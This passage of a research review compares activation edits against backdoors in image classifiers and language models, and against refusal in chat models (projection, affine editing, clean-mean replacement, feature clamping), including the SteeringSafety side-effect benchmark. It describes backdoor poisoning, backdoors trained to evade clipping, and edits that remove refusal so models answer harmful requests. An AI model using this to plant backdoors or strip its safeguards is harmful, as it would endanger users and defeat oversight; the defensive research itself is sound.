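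Before the edit, the WaNet model gave the target label to about 158 clean test images, 75 of them correctly. Afterwards it gave the label to about 15, of which 14 were correct. Poisoning had made the model overuse the label, and projection overcorrected by a wide margin. The TrojanNN model stopped recognising the class altogether, yet its overall accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. The damage was milder on Tiny ImageNet. With 10 per cent poisoning, recall fell from 94 to 70 per cent for WaNet but by only 4 points for SSBA and TrojanNN.

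A likely explanation is that triggered images and clean images of the target class both produce evidence for the same label, so the backdoor direction contains some of that evidence. Clean-mean replacement would not obviously do better, because it also gives every image the same coordinate. Capping would leave clean images of the target class unaffected only if their coordinates were below the threshold.

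### Replacing whole modules with averages

An earlier, cruder edit to language models resembles clamping. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced the entire output of an attention or feed-forward module with its average over inputs without the trigger, including both harmless and toxic text.

Their larger model was GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters. They trained it on passages from books, 3 per cent of which contained a three-word trigger followed later by a toxic sentence. They measured attack success as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output on triggered prompts. It was only 0.29 before any edit, so the backdoor was weak.

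Averaging the first feed-forward module lowered this figure to zero, but the model stopped writing coherent language. Averaging the second, third, fourth or sixth one alone lowered it to between 0.13 and 0.19. The main test averaged the second and third together:

| Measure | Before | After averaging two modules |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Accidental trigger rate | 0.03 | 0.01 |
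| Validation loss | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Validation loss, GPT-2 without a backdoor | 3.35 | 3.43 |

Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts held-out text. A rise of 0.09 means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about 9 per cent. The loss rose almost as much in the model without a backdoor, so most of the increase seems to come from removing what the modules normally contribute. The paper describes the test text inconsistently, once as ordinary web text and elsewhere as the poisoned data.

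Lamparth and Reuel got better results with a linear function as the replacement than with a constant. The function kept two directions of each module's output, and by adjusting its strength they lowered attack success to 0.07 with the same loss of 3.34.

In toy models with three layers, averaging any one feed-forward module removed the backdoor completely. But in one of these models, averaging an attention module strengthened the backdoor, raising the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words after a trigger from 23 to 63 per cent.

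### Clipping every neuron in an image classifier

In *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) capped each neuron's activation because backdoors in image classifiers often produce unusually large activations and excessive confidence in the target class. In convolutional layers, which apply the same filter across the image, all neurons in one feature map share a cap.

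The defender needs a small set of clean images but no knowledge of the trigger. An optimisation procedure sets the bounds:

1. Every bound starts at 1, and the network runs with the bounds in place.
2. For each class, the procedure searches for artificial images that make the network as confident as possible in that class.
3. It adjusts the bounds to reduce this confidence while keeping the class scores on clean images close to the original ones.
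4. It puts more weight on reducing confidence while accuracy on the clean set stays above a chosen level, such as 95 per cent, and less weight when accuracy falls below it.

The results on CIFAR-10 are averages over several models:

| Trigger | Attack success, before / after | Clean accuracy, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNet) | 99.4% / 2.2% | 91.6% / 88.4% |
| Patch blended into the image | 95.1% / 4.0% | 91.6% / 88.2% |
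| Warping (WaNet) | 96.3% / 4.2% | 90.9% / 88.0% |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.3% / 1.7% | 90.7% / 89.0% |
| Patch, with poisoned images correctly labelled | 94.1% / 1.7% | 88.7% / 86.2% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.3% / 26.2% | 91.3% / 87.9% |
| No backdoor | – | 91.4% / 87.5% |

The last row shows the side effect alone, since there was no backdoor to remove. Clipping raised the error rate from 8.6 to 12.5 per cent. On a set of traffic signs, it nearly doubled the error rate of networks without a backdoor, from 5.1 to 9.9 per cent. On CIFAR-100, it lowered their accuracy by only about one point.

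Clipping leaves much of the chessboard trigger's effect in place because the trigger raises activations only slightly above their clean levels. Attackers can also train a backdoor to stay within the clipping bounds. Wang and colleagues did this by penalising triggered activations that exceeded the bounds. With the strongest penalty, 53 per cent of attacks still succeeded after clipping, but the network's clean accuracy had fallen to 78 per cent before any defence was applied, which might reveal the attack. Backdoors can evade a cap along a single direction in the same way.

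A second version of the method flags an image if clipping reduces the network's confidence by an unusual amount. It keeps the original network's answer for unflagged images. For flagged images, it uses the clipped network's answer but excludes the label the original network chose. This lowered attack success on the chessboard trigger to 0.5 per cent and raised accuracy on clean images from 87.5 to 89.0 per cent, still 2.4 points below the unedited network. Only flagged images can lose a correct label, so the method must have flagged at least 2.4 per cent of clean images, although its threshold was meant to flag 0.5 per cent.

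### Many neurons or one direction

Clipping every neuron gives a clean input many more chances to be altered than capping a single direction does. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and each exceeds its bound on one clean input in a thousand, independently of the others. About 63 per cent of clean inputs would then have at least one activation clipped, whereas an equally loose cap on a single direction would change 0.1 per cent.

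Bounds on individual neurons can also miss a backdoor that a cap on one direction would catch. If a shift of 10 units is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each neuron moves by only about 0.3, which may be within its normal range, but the coordinate along the backdoor direction still moves by 10. This matters in transformers because, as Karayalçin and colleagues point out, features in the residual stream do not necessarily align with individual neurons.

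Neuron clipping needs no triggered examples and can act on several backdoor directions at once. It also suggests that a defender could set a cap along the backdoor direction by tuning it to preserve the model's output probabilities on clean prompts, instead of taking a fixed percentile of past coordinates.

### Clamping features in backdoored language models

Later work on backdoors has moved from whole modules and neurons to narrower targets. NEEDLE edits single directions. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) clamp features of a sparse autoencoder. They score each feature by the difference in its average strength between possibly triggered inputs and known clean ones, divided by its normal variation, and select the features with the largest scores.

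The edit clamps the activation along several directions at once. For each selected feature, it adds (z* − z)w to the activation, where z is the feature's strength, z* is its reference value and w is its direction. It changes nothing else. The reference values come from either the public model before any fine-tuning or a copy fine-tuned on clean data.

Zeng and colleagues tested three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On news topics and film-review sentiment, attack success was at least 91.8 per cent before clamping. Clamping to the public model's values reduced it to at most 15.2 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across 36 backdoored models. Clamping to values from the clean fine-tuned copy reduced attack success to at most 11.9 per cent and raised clean accuracy by an average of 0.6 points.

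The side effects therefore depend considerably on the target value, but the better reference requires a clean model trained for the same task, which a defender rarely has. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success they could reach with little loss of clean accuracy, rather than fixing the settings in advance.

They tested only clamping, but their feature measurements also help compare the other edits. The next table shows how far subtraction and projection would move the clean average of three features from backdoored Gemma models if applied to each feature alone.

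| Feature's response to the trigger | Clean average | Triggered average | Clean movement, subtraction | Clean movement, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly inactive without it | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 0.4 |
| Active on clean text, stronger with it | 28.7 | 52.9 | 24.2 | 28.7 |
| Active on clean text, switched off by it | 13.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 |

Clean-mean replacement would leave all three clean averages unchanged. Projection barely changes the first feature's clean average but moves the second's further than subtraction does. It is the wrong edit for the third feature because it leaves triggered inputs at zero and moves clean inputs to zero as well, which is the value the trigger normally produces.

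The mix of features depends on the attack. When attackers relabelled the poisoned examples, features that need the trigger made up 47 per cent of those contributing most to the backdoor. When attackers kept the correct labels and added the trigger only to examples of the target class, the largest group, at 46 per cent, included features shared with clean text. Projection should therefore do more harm when used against the second kind of attack, although nobody has tested this. That group also includes features that fit none of the paper's other categories, so its size is only a rough guide to how many features are shared.

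### From image labels to generated text

The damage to the target class is probably the most transferable result from the image experiments. A backdoor in a chat model may also use behaviour that the model needs on clean prompts, such as refusing. Average scores can hide damage to that behaviour, as they hid the TrojanNN model's loss of a whole class. A defender should therefore test the behaviour separately, on clean prompts that call for it.

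The small losses in clean accuracy seen in classifiers carry over less well to language models. A classifier gives one answer per image, and an edit changes that answer only if a different class gets the highest score. A language model generates many tokens, and each one affects those that follow. If an edit changed each token with an independent probability of 1 per cent, about 87 per cent of 200-token answers would contain at least one change. Many of these changes would be harmless, but some would alter the rest of the answer.

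A classifier also always returns one of its labels, while a language model can produce incoherent text. When Marshall and colleagues projected out a refusal direction in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a model without a backdoor, it wrote nonsense. Zeng and colleagues used language models mostly for tasks resembling classification, and they list open-ended writing among the settings still to be tested.

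## Affine concept editing tested on refusal

Marshall and colleagues applied fixed addition, projection and clean-mean replacement to refusal in ordinary chat models. Their experiments are useful here because this comparison is still missing for backdoors. In the analogy to backdoors, harmful prompts correspond to triggered inputs and harmless prompts to clean ones.

Marshall and colleagues steered refusal in ten open-weight models, including Llama 3 70B. They took harmful requests and harmless instructions from the public datasets AdvBench and Alpaca, respectively. The affine edit changed every token's activation at the output of one layer near the middle of the model. They used Llama 3 70B, prompted with five worked examples, to classify each response as a refusal or not.

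### Standardised steering

Marshall and colleagues call a steering method standardised if its parameter determines how much of a behaviour the model shows, whatever the prompt. Setting the parameter to 1 should produce the behaviour and setting it to 0 should remove it. For refusal, the model should refuse to give a cake recipe at 1 and comply with a dangerous request at 0.

Adding a fixed vector fails this test because it moves every activation by the same amount, which preserves the differences between prompts. Suppose, as in the first worked example, that the average coordinate is 4 for harmless prompts and 14 for harmful ones. The table shows where fixed addition and affine editing would move these averages.

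| Steering parameter | Fixed addition, harmless / harmful | Affine editing, harmless / harmful |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 / 4 | −6 / −6 |
| 0 | 4 / 14 | 4 / 4 |
| 1 | 14 / 24 | 14 / 14 |

No setting of fixed addition makes the model respond alike to harmful and harmless prompts. At 0, the addition does nothing, so the model still refuses harmful requests. At −1, it is mean-difference subtraction, which has the side effect on harmless prompts already described.

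Projection gives both groups the same coordinate, and Marshall and colleagues accept that it is more standardised than addition. But they object that nobody knows in advance how much refusal a coordinate of zero represents.

A perfectly standardised method would give harmful and harmless prompts the same probability of refusal at every setting. On Llama 3 8B, the two probabilities, plotted over a range of settings, were much closer under affine editing than under addition. Affine editing also did better on the other models, although on some of them no method fully controlled refusal.

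### Nonsense from projection in a recurrent model

The evidence against projection comes from Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent network. It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. Marshall and colleagues asked the model for help with a cyberattack. After projection, it produced a string of digits, punctuation and word fragments. After affine editing with the parameter at zero, which is clean-mean replacement, it wrote a coherent answer. They inspected the activations and concluded that projection was too strong an intervention in this model, though not in Llama 2.

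The likely explanation is that the model's average coordinate on harmless prompts is far from zero. If both edits use the same direction, layer and tokens, they remove the same variation between prompts, and differ only in that clean-mean replacement adds back a constant, the harmless average. If restoring that constant turns nonsense into coherent text, the average must be large enough to affect the output. Marshall and colleagues do not report the average for this model, so this is an inference.

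The projection and the affine edit may also have been applied to different numbers of layers. "Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function" describes its projection as a replication of the method of Arditi and colleagues, who edited every layer, while its own affine edit covers one. The paper does not report how many layers the projection covered in the recurrent model. If it covered all of them, the number of layers could explain some of the damage.

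The published example is a harmful request, which corresponds to a triggered input in the backdoor setting. Projection also sets the coordinate to zero on harmless prompts. If that zero value causes the damage, answers to harmless prompts should get worse too, but the paper gives no example of this.

The refusal score might not have revealed the failure, since a string of digits isn't a refusal. Dang and Ngo later showed how unreliable automatic judges can be on such text. They gave two standard safety classifiers 120 answers that had collapsed into repetition after projection. One classifier judged 1.7 per cent harmful and the other 98.3 per cent, although the two agreed on fluent text.

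### A later comparison on eight transformers

In the last-layer experiments described earlier, Dang and Ngo also compared projection with clean-mean replacement along the same refusal direction. An edit at that layer changes the next-token scores but not the information available to attention at later tokens. Dang and Ngo note that this differs from the middle-layer edit used by Marshall and colleagues.

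In Gemma-2-9B, the results resembled those from the recurrent model. Projection made half of the answers to harmful requests collapse into repetition, compared with about 1 per cent after clean-mean replacement. The coordinate, which Dang and Ngo measured as a share of the activation's length, averaged 0.44 on harmless prompts, far from zero. Removing half of the component made 1 per cent of answers collapse, and removing three-quarters raised this to 20 per cent.

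Zero can be the wrong target for a different reason, as in Llama-3.2-3B, where the average coordinate was −0.28 on harmless prompts and 0.32 on harmful ones. Projection therefore moved the harmful prompts only about halfway to the harmless average, and afterwards 86 per cent of the answers to harmful requests still opened with a refusal. Projection could leave a backdoor partly active in the same way if the clean and triggered averages lie on opposite sides of zero.

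The next table gives the results for all eight models. A harmless answer counts as changed if less than half of its text matches the original, by a standard measure of string similarity. The harmful-response rate excludes collapsed answers, and a higher rate means the edit removed more refusal.

| Model | Harmless answers changed, projection | Harmless answers changed, clean-mean replacement | Harmful-response rate, projection | Harmful-response rate, clean-mean replacement |
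|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.2% | 60.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2% | 41.0% | 52.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.5% | 55.0% | 38.6% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.5% | 69.7% | 29.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.2% | 71.7% | 10.3% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.2% | 72.2% | 14.4% | 13.9% |

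Clean-mean replacement removed at least as much refusal as projection on most models, and far more on the two Llamas. It changed fewer harmless answers than projection on Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, but about 27 percentage points more on each Llama. The Llama result appears to contradict the earlier calculation, in which clean-mean replacement always moves clean activations less than projection does.

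The calculation assumes that the clean mean describes the tokens being edited, but Dang and Ngo estimated the mean at the last token of the prompt and then edited every token of the answer. When they checked the mean on generated text, it was off by 0.21 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.19 on Gemma-2-9B, in opposite directions.

These errors fit the table well. On Llama-3.1-8B, the harmless average was −0.21 at the end of the prompt, so an error of 0.21 suggests that the average in generated text was close to zero. Projection would then have been nearly the right edit for most of the answer, while clean-mean replacement would have moved each token away from its usual position. On Gemma-2-9B, by the same reasoning, the average in generated text would be about 0.25. Projection would miss it by 0.25 and clean-mean replacement by 0.19, and the two edits changed almost the same number of harmless answers.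 This reading depends on how Dang and Ngo define the sign of the error, which they don't state.

Estimating the mean on generated text made the edit more selective. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the ratio of the average change on harmful prompts to the average change on harmless text from 3.2 to 14.8. On Gemma-2-9B, the ratio rose only from 1.6 to 3.4. Dang and Ngo do not report how many harmless answers the improved edit would change.

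Many of the changed answers were no worse than the originals. A language model compared edited and original answers to the harmless prompts, and on seven of the models the shares of better and worse edited answers differed by no more than 10 percentage points for either edit. The exception was clean-mean replacement on Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answer was worse in 28 per cent of comparisons and better in 4.5 per cent. On the same model and prompts, projection made answers better about as often as worse, even though it had made many answers to harmful requests incoherent. A defender therefore can't use coherent answers to triggered prompts as evidence that clean answers are intact.

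### Choosing the layer and direction

Marshall and colleagues chose each model's layer by inspecting the steered output. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) object that this manual step is laborious and hard to reproduce. They also criticize it for using only the last token of the prompt and for testing a direction only by whether the model's output looks like a refusal.

Their alternative selects the direction from activations alone:

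1. It computes a candidate direction at each layer for each of the last five tokens of the formatted prompt.
2. It adds each candidate to the activations on harmless prompts and projects it out on harmful ones.
3. It measures whether the edited harmless activations now point the same way as ordinary harmful ones, and whether the edited harmful activations point the same way as ordinary harmless ones. It uses only the tenth of layers where the two groups normally differ most.
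4. It picks the candidate with the highest total similarity, after excluding late layers and directions that cause a high KL divergence on harmless prompts.

Siu and colleagues report that this procedure steers refusal about as well as earlier methods. A backdoor defender could use it to look for a layer where the edit makes triggered activations resemble clean ones, without having to recognise the attacker's output. This resemblance would not guarantee that clean answers stay the same, so the KL divergence check would matter just as much.

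The experiments in *COSMIC* are less useful for isolating the effect of the clean mean. Siu and colleagues follow the original methods, applying affine editing at one layer and projection at every layer, so any difference between the two methods' results could come from either the target value or the number of layers. They also left out the first generation of Qwen models, partly because of software problems and partly because these models had refused abnormally in earlier work on affine editing.

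### Imperfect control of refusal

Affine editing did not fully standardise refusal. In theory, a setting of 0 should remove refusal and a setting of 1 should produce it, but settings slightly outside this range worked best. When Marshall and colleagues edited layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, settings of −0.5 and 1.5 gave nearly perfect control.

They suggest that the estimated direction may be flawed, or that the edit may not erase refusal completely. LEACE's poor results aren't surprising if linear information at the last prompt token wasn't causing the problem. Clean-mean replacement already makes the harmful and harmless means equal there, which is enough to defeat any linear classifier. Later layers could still use nonlinear information, or differences at other tokens, where the means weren't matched.

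*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some support to the idea of a flawed direction. It estimates refusal directions from 11 different sets of prompts and finds that they are geometrically distinct. Adding any of them has a similar effect on how often a model refuses, and the choice of direction mainly changes how the model words the refusal. The effects of projection vary more, but projecting out one direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppresses refusal broadly. A direction based on AdvBench alone may therefore miss some kinds of refusal. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence may be easier to capture, but if a backdoor makes a model comply with many kinds of harmful request, a single estimated direction could likewise miss some of them.

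Going below 0 would hurt a backdoor defender by changing clean activations more. A setting of −0.5 moves the average clean activation by half of the trigger's shift. In the first worked example, this would put the target at −1 instead of 4 and raise the mean squared change on clean inputs from 1 to 26. The change under projection was 17, so the overshoot would cancel the advantage of using the clean mean.

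### Transferring the results to backdoors

Standardisation is the wrong goal for most of what a defender wants to preserve. A standardised edit at 0 makes a model answer dangerous requests it would normally refuse, a severe off-target effect for anyone who wants to keep using the model safely. Marshall and colleagues note that standardised steering suits someone who wants total control of a behaviour but may not suit someone who only wants to adjust it slightly.

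The same edit should disturb the model much less on clean prompts when applied to a backdoor direction. Refusal varies widely across ordinary prompts, so setting every prompt to the same level destroys information that the model uses. A backdoor is inactive on all clean prompts, so their coordinates along its direction should already be close to the clean mean, and replacing them with that mean should change little. This argument is weaker when the backdoor direction overlaps with refusal, as Kim and colleagues found for several backdoors.

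Marshall and colleagues measured only refusal, so their experiments can't show how little the edit would change a model's behavior on clean inputs. They ran no capability benchmark and reported no KL divergence. Their closest test to a clean input was a harmless prompt with the parameter at 0, and there the scoring model checked only that the steered model had not refused. An answer that the edit made shorter, vaguer or wrong would have received the same score.

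Projection's failures are easier to generalize to backdoor directions because they depend on where the average activations lie, not on what the direction represents. A defender who measures the average clean coordinate before projecting should include the tokens of generated answers as well as the end of the prompt, because Dang and Ngo's results suggest that setting the coordinate to zero can work well at one of these positions and poorly at the other.

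## Side effects measured across steering methods: the SteeringSafety benchmark

Marshall and colleagues measured little besides refusal, so their experiments show little about what else each edit changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for measuring these side effects in *SteeringControl*. They steer a model on one behaviour and test it on many others. The current version appeared at the ICML conference in 2026 under the title *SteeringSafety*.

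None of the models contains a backdoor. The closest parallel is again the removal of refusal.

### Models, behaviours and methods

The main experiments use the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The first version of the work had no Gemma model. Siu and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to see whether the results depend on model size.

They steer five main behaviours:

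- Refusal: the edit should make the model comply with harmful requests.
- Extrinsic hallucination: the edit should reduce false answers to factual questions based on Wikipedia.
- Intrinsic hallucination: the edit should reduce answers that conflict with a text supplied in the prompt.
- Explicit bias: the edit should reduce agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups.
- Implicit bias: the edit should reduce stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions.

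Some secondary tests cover social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products, claiming human traits, and fostering a false friendship with the user. Others cover reasoning, common misconceptions, moral judgement, political views and "sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase. When steering targets refusal, the hallucination and bias tests also count as secondary.

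The benchmark compares five methods, but they use only three kinds of edit:

| Method | Edit | Source of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| DIM | Projection | Difference of means |
| ACE | Affine editing | Difference of means |
| CAA | Fixed addition | Difference of means, with prompts rewritten as two-choice questions |
| PCA | Fixed addition | The direction along which activations vary most |
| LAT | Fixed addition | The main direction among differences between randomly paired activations |

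PCA and LAT find a direction without using the labels. Only PCA then uses the labels to choose the direction's sign. Unlike PCA and LAT, CAA edits only the tokens after the user's instruction.

For refusal, the affine edit sets the coordinate to its average on harmless prompts, so it is clean-mean replacement. For hallucination and bias, the comparison examples contain incorrect answers, so the published formula, taken literally, sets the coordinate to its average for incorrect answers. A backdoor defender would not choose that target, so the refusal results are the most useful ones here.

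### Scoring effectiveness and side effects

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves. If y is the score before the edit and y′ the score after it, effectiveness is (y′ − y)/(1 − y). For example, an edit that raises compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 64 per cent has an effectiveness of 0.60/0.96, or about 0.63.

Siu and colleagues call side effects "entanglement" and score them as the root mean square of the changes on the n tests that were not the target:

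√[(1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²].

Squaring stops a gain on one test from cancelling a loss on another. The current version also separates harmful changes from beneficial ones. When the target was refusal, the harmful part was 3.6 percentage points and the beneficial part was 5.5 on the tests of misconceptions and sneaking. The combined score is √(3.6² + 5.5²), or 6.6 points, and harmful changes make up 30 per cent of the squared total.

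Changes within a single test can still cancel out. If an edit corrects 50 of 500 answers and makes 50 correct ones wrong, the test score stays the same and the side-effect score is zero, although a defender who wants to preserve clean behaviour would count 100 changed answers.

For each method and model, the researchers tried every second layer across the middle of the network. They discarded any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on harmless instructions, measured only at the last token of the prompt. From the rest, they kept the setting that worked best on validation prompts.

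### Projection and affine editing on refusal

The next table compares the two edits on refusal. Siu and colleagues report the ratio of effectiveness to side effects, where higher is better. The last column estimates the side effects by dividing the harmful-response rate by that ratio. The rate is close to the effectiveness because the unedited models rarely comply, but the estimate is still rough because the rates come from about 170 validation prompts and the ratios from a separate test set.

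| Model | Layer, projection / affine | Harmful-response rate, projection / affine | Ratio, projection / affine | Estimated side effects in points, projection / affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | none / 14 | none / 54.2% | none / 5.96 | none / 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 / 14 | 79.5% / 64.5% | 6.70 / 7.91 | 12 / 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 17 / 17 | 73.5% / 53.0% | 4.69 / 3.96 | 16 / 13 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27 / 25 | 71.7% / 71.1% | 7.63 / 8.54 | 9 / 8 |
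| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15 / 19 | 77.7% / 60.8% | 4.62 / 9.68 | 17 / 6 |

Affine editing has the better ratio on three of the four models with results for both edits, and smaller estimated side effects on all four. It also removes less refusal on all four, so some of its advantage may come from being a weaker edit.

Two rows help separate these explanations. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, the edits remove almost the same amount of refusal, and their estimated side effects differ by only about one point. On the smallest Qwen, both edits use layer 17 and therefore the same direction, and projection has the better ratio. The large gap on the 7-billion-parameter model may be due as much to the different layers as to the different target values.

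The most direct evidence about harmless prompts comes from Gemma, where every projection tested exceeded the KL limit, while an affine edit that substantially reduced refusal stayed within it. Without the limit, projection at layer 14 raised the harmful-response rate to 72.3 per cent. Dang and Ngo's results on the same model also suggest that projection has more effect on harmless prompts, since it changed more harmless answers than clean-mean replacement did.

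The number of edited layers might also explain part of the Gemma result. If the benchmark, like *COSMIC*, projects at every layer but applies the affine edit at only one, projection could disturb the model's processing of harmless prompts at many more layers.

### Secondary behaviours that moved

The following table gives the root-mean-square change in percentage points, pooled across all five methods and the three main models. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as better.

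| Behaviour tested | Target: refusal | Target: hallucination | Target: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Misconceptions and sneaking | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The refusal column probably understates the side effects of projection and affine editing, because it includes three methods that barely affected refusal. With the KL limit in place, fixed addition did not raise the harmful-response rate above 6.6 per cent on any model.

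In *SteeringSafety*, removing refusal made sycophancy and false friendship significantly worse. Its effect on moral judgement and explicit bias varied by model, from severe damage on Llama to almost none on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen. The largest losses were 76 per cent on a social behaviour and 26 per cent on moral judgement. Steering against hallucination moved Llama's political answers up to 21 per cent to the right and Gemma's up to 19 per cent to the left.

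Harmful changes were more common and larger than beneficial ones. Of 990 changes on secondary tests, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes accounted for 84 per cent of the sum of the squared changes.

The social scores should be read with some caution. Each test has about 110 prompts, and GPT-4o grades the answers. Its agreement with human graders averages 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the classifier that judges harmful responses. Some of the drop in scores may also reflect the intended effect, since a model that has lost its tendency to refuse harmful requests may also be less willing to contradict a user or turn down an offer of friendship.

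Reasoning hardly changed, even on long documents. Siu and colleagues gave four of the models 180 multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 32,000 tokens. After projection or affine editing against refusal, accuracy changed by −2.2 to +3.3 percentage points, a difference of at most six questions.

### Rankings on hallucination and bias

The ranking of the edits changes with the target. This table gives the ratio of effectiveness to side effects for the main models.

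| Target and model | Projection | Affine editing | Fixed addition: CAA / PCA / LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.66 | −0.96 | 0.04 / −0.79 / −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.79 / 1.76 / 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 0.49 | 1.20 | 0.24 / 0.58 / 0.92 |
| Bias, Gemma | 5.22 | 2.00 | −0.41 / 1.77 / 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 5.61 | 4.19 | 4.26 / 2.13 / 1.42 |
| Bias, Qwen | 6.88 | 2.15 | −0.05 / 5.31 / 8.37 |

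Projection beats affine editing on bias in all three models, whereas affine editing usually does better on refusal. Fixed addition has the best ratio in four of the six rows, but which version is best depends on the model and target. PCA and LAT results can differ widely on the same row even though both methods add a fixed vector, so how a method finds its direction can matter as much as the edit.

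A high ratio on bias can come from a weak edit with small side effects. No method reached 20 per cent effectiveness on bias, so a ratio of 7 could mean a 7 per cent improvement with side effects of one point. Negative ratios are misleading for ranking because larger side effects raise the score. An edit that makes the target 2 per cent worse with side effects of 2 points scores −1, while the same edit with side effects of 4 points scores −0.5.

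The ranking is only partly stable across the three Qwen sizes, although Siu and colleagues describe it as stable. For example, LAT has the best ratio on bias at every size, but projection's ratio on bias rises from −2.75 on the smallest model to 0.54 on the middle one and 6.88 on the largest. Projection also ranks above affine editing on refusal in the smallest model.

SteeringSafety offers several explanations for these patterns and notes that its data can't distinguish between them. One is that a difference of means suits refusal because harmful and harmless prompts are sharply separated, but suits hallucination less well because hallucination isn't a single property. A backdoor with a fixed trigger resembles refusal in this respect.

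### Edits of unequal strength

The benchmark is least fair to fixed addition. It scales every direction to length one and tries whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3, so each addition moves an activation by at most 3 units. If the two means were 10 units apart, as in the first worked example, the strongest addition in the benchmark would be less than a third the size of a mean-difference subtraction.

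The validation results suggest that this limit mattered. When Siu and colleagues dropped the KL limit, the settings for all three versions of fixed addition stayed the same on Gemma and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, and harmful-response rates stayed below 4 per cent, so the KL limit wasn't what had kept those rates low. On Llama, dropping it raised the rate from 1.2 to 57.8 per cent for LAT and from 6.6 to 52.4 per cent for PCA. A step of 3 units may be large compared with Llama's activations but small compared with those of the other two models.

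For CAA on refusal, the search chose a coefficient of 3 as often as −3. Adding the direction apparently worked about as well as subtracting it, as one would expect if neither did much. The low side effects of fixed addition on refusal are therefore no evidence that mean-difference subtraction has few side effects when it works.

Dividing effectiveness by side effects doesn't correct for differences in strength. Side effects can grow faster than effectiveness as an edit gets stronger, so a weaker method can look more precise. For example, an edit might have an effectiveness of 0.5 and side effects of 4 points at half strength, and 0.8 and 10 points at full strength. Its ratio would fall from 12.5 to 8, although the direction and the kind of edit are the same.

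SteeringSafety runs its projection and affine edits only at full strength, so it does not compare side effects at equal effectiveness. A fairer experiment would make that comparison, using the same direction, layers and tokens for every edit and running each at several strengths. Projection can remove part of the coordinate, affine editing can move it part of the way to the clean mean, and fixed addition can add a fraction of the mean difference.

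### Relevance to clean inputs of a backdoored model

The size of these side effects is a poor guide for defending against backdoors, because a backdoor direction should vary much less across clean prompts than refusal does. The figures are more relevant to a backdoor that overlaps with refusal, as several of Kim and colleagues' backdoors did.

The experiments also fall short of what a defender needs, which is to suppress nearly every triggered response. After projection or affine editing, models gave no harmful answer to roughly 20 to 47 per cent of harmful requests. The benchmark doesn't test permanent edits to the weights. It also limits written answers to 64 tokens, so it can't detect a model that starts well and then drifts into nonsense.

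The benchmark's scoring can also hide damage that users would notice. Across the steered Llama runs with the KL limit, 67 per cent of responses to the political questions were not one of the offered letters. The researchers therefore measured political leaning by comparing the model's probabilities for the letters, which ignores the failure to answer. Some of those failures may also occur without steering.

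SteeringSafety's choice of tests applies to backdoor defense better than its numbers do. Reasoning scores changed by about one point while social and moral scores changed by around ten, so a defender who ran only capability benchmarks would miss most of the damage. The secondary prompts contain no trigger, and a defender could run them on a backdoored model before and after an edit, comparing individual answers as well as averages.

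A defender can also easily adopt the KL limit, since it needs only clean prompts and the unedited model. Removing it often more than doubled side effects in the benchmark. It is better to measure the divergence over whole answers, because a check at the last prompt token covers only the first token of the reply. Siu and colleagues also tested a conditional version that edits only prompts resembling the target. On refusal, it was as effective as the unrestricted edits, and its side effects were close to those under the KL limit.

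## Capping and target values compared with fixed addition

SteeringSafety did not include capping, and we found no test of capping along a single direction in a language model with a planted backdoor. The closest experiments involve chat models that drift out of their assistant persona, a coding model that cheats on tests, and models that lie. In the last two, the researchers also compared selective edits with adding a fixed vector to every token.

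### Capping along the Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* finds a direction for the assistant persona by comparing chat models' default responses with their responses in character. Three models played 275 characters, including a jester, a ghost and a consultant, and answered 240 questions as each one. They also answered the same questions in their default manner. The paper averages the residual stream over each response. At every layer, it then subtracts the mean for responses that were fully in character from the mean for default responses. A high coordinate along this axis means the model is behaving like its usual assistant self.

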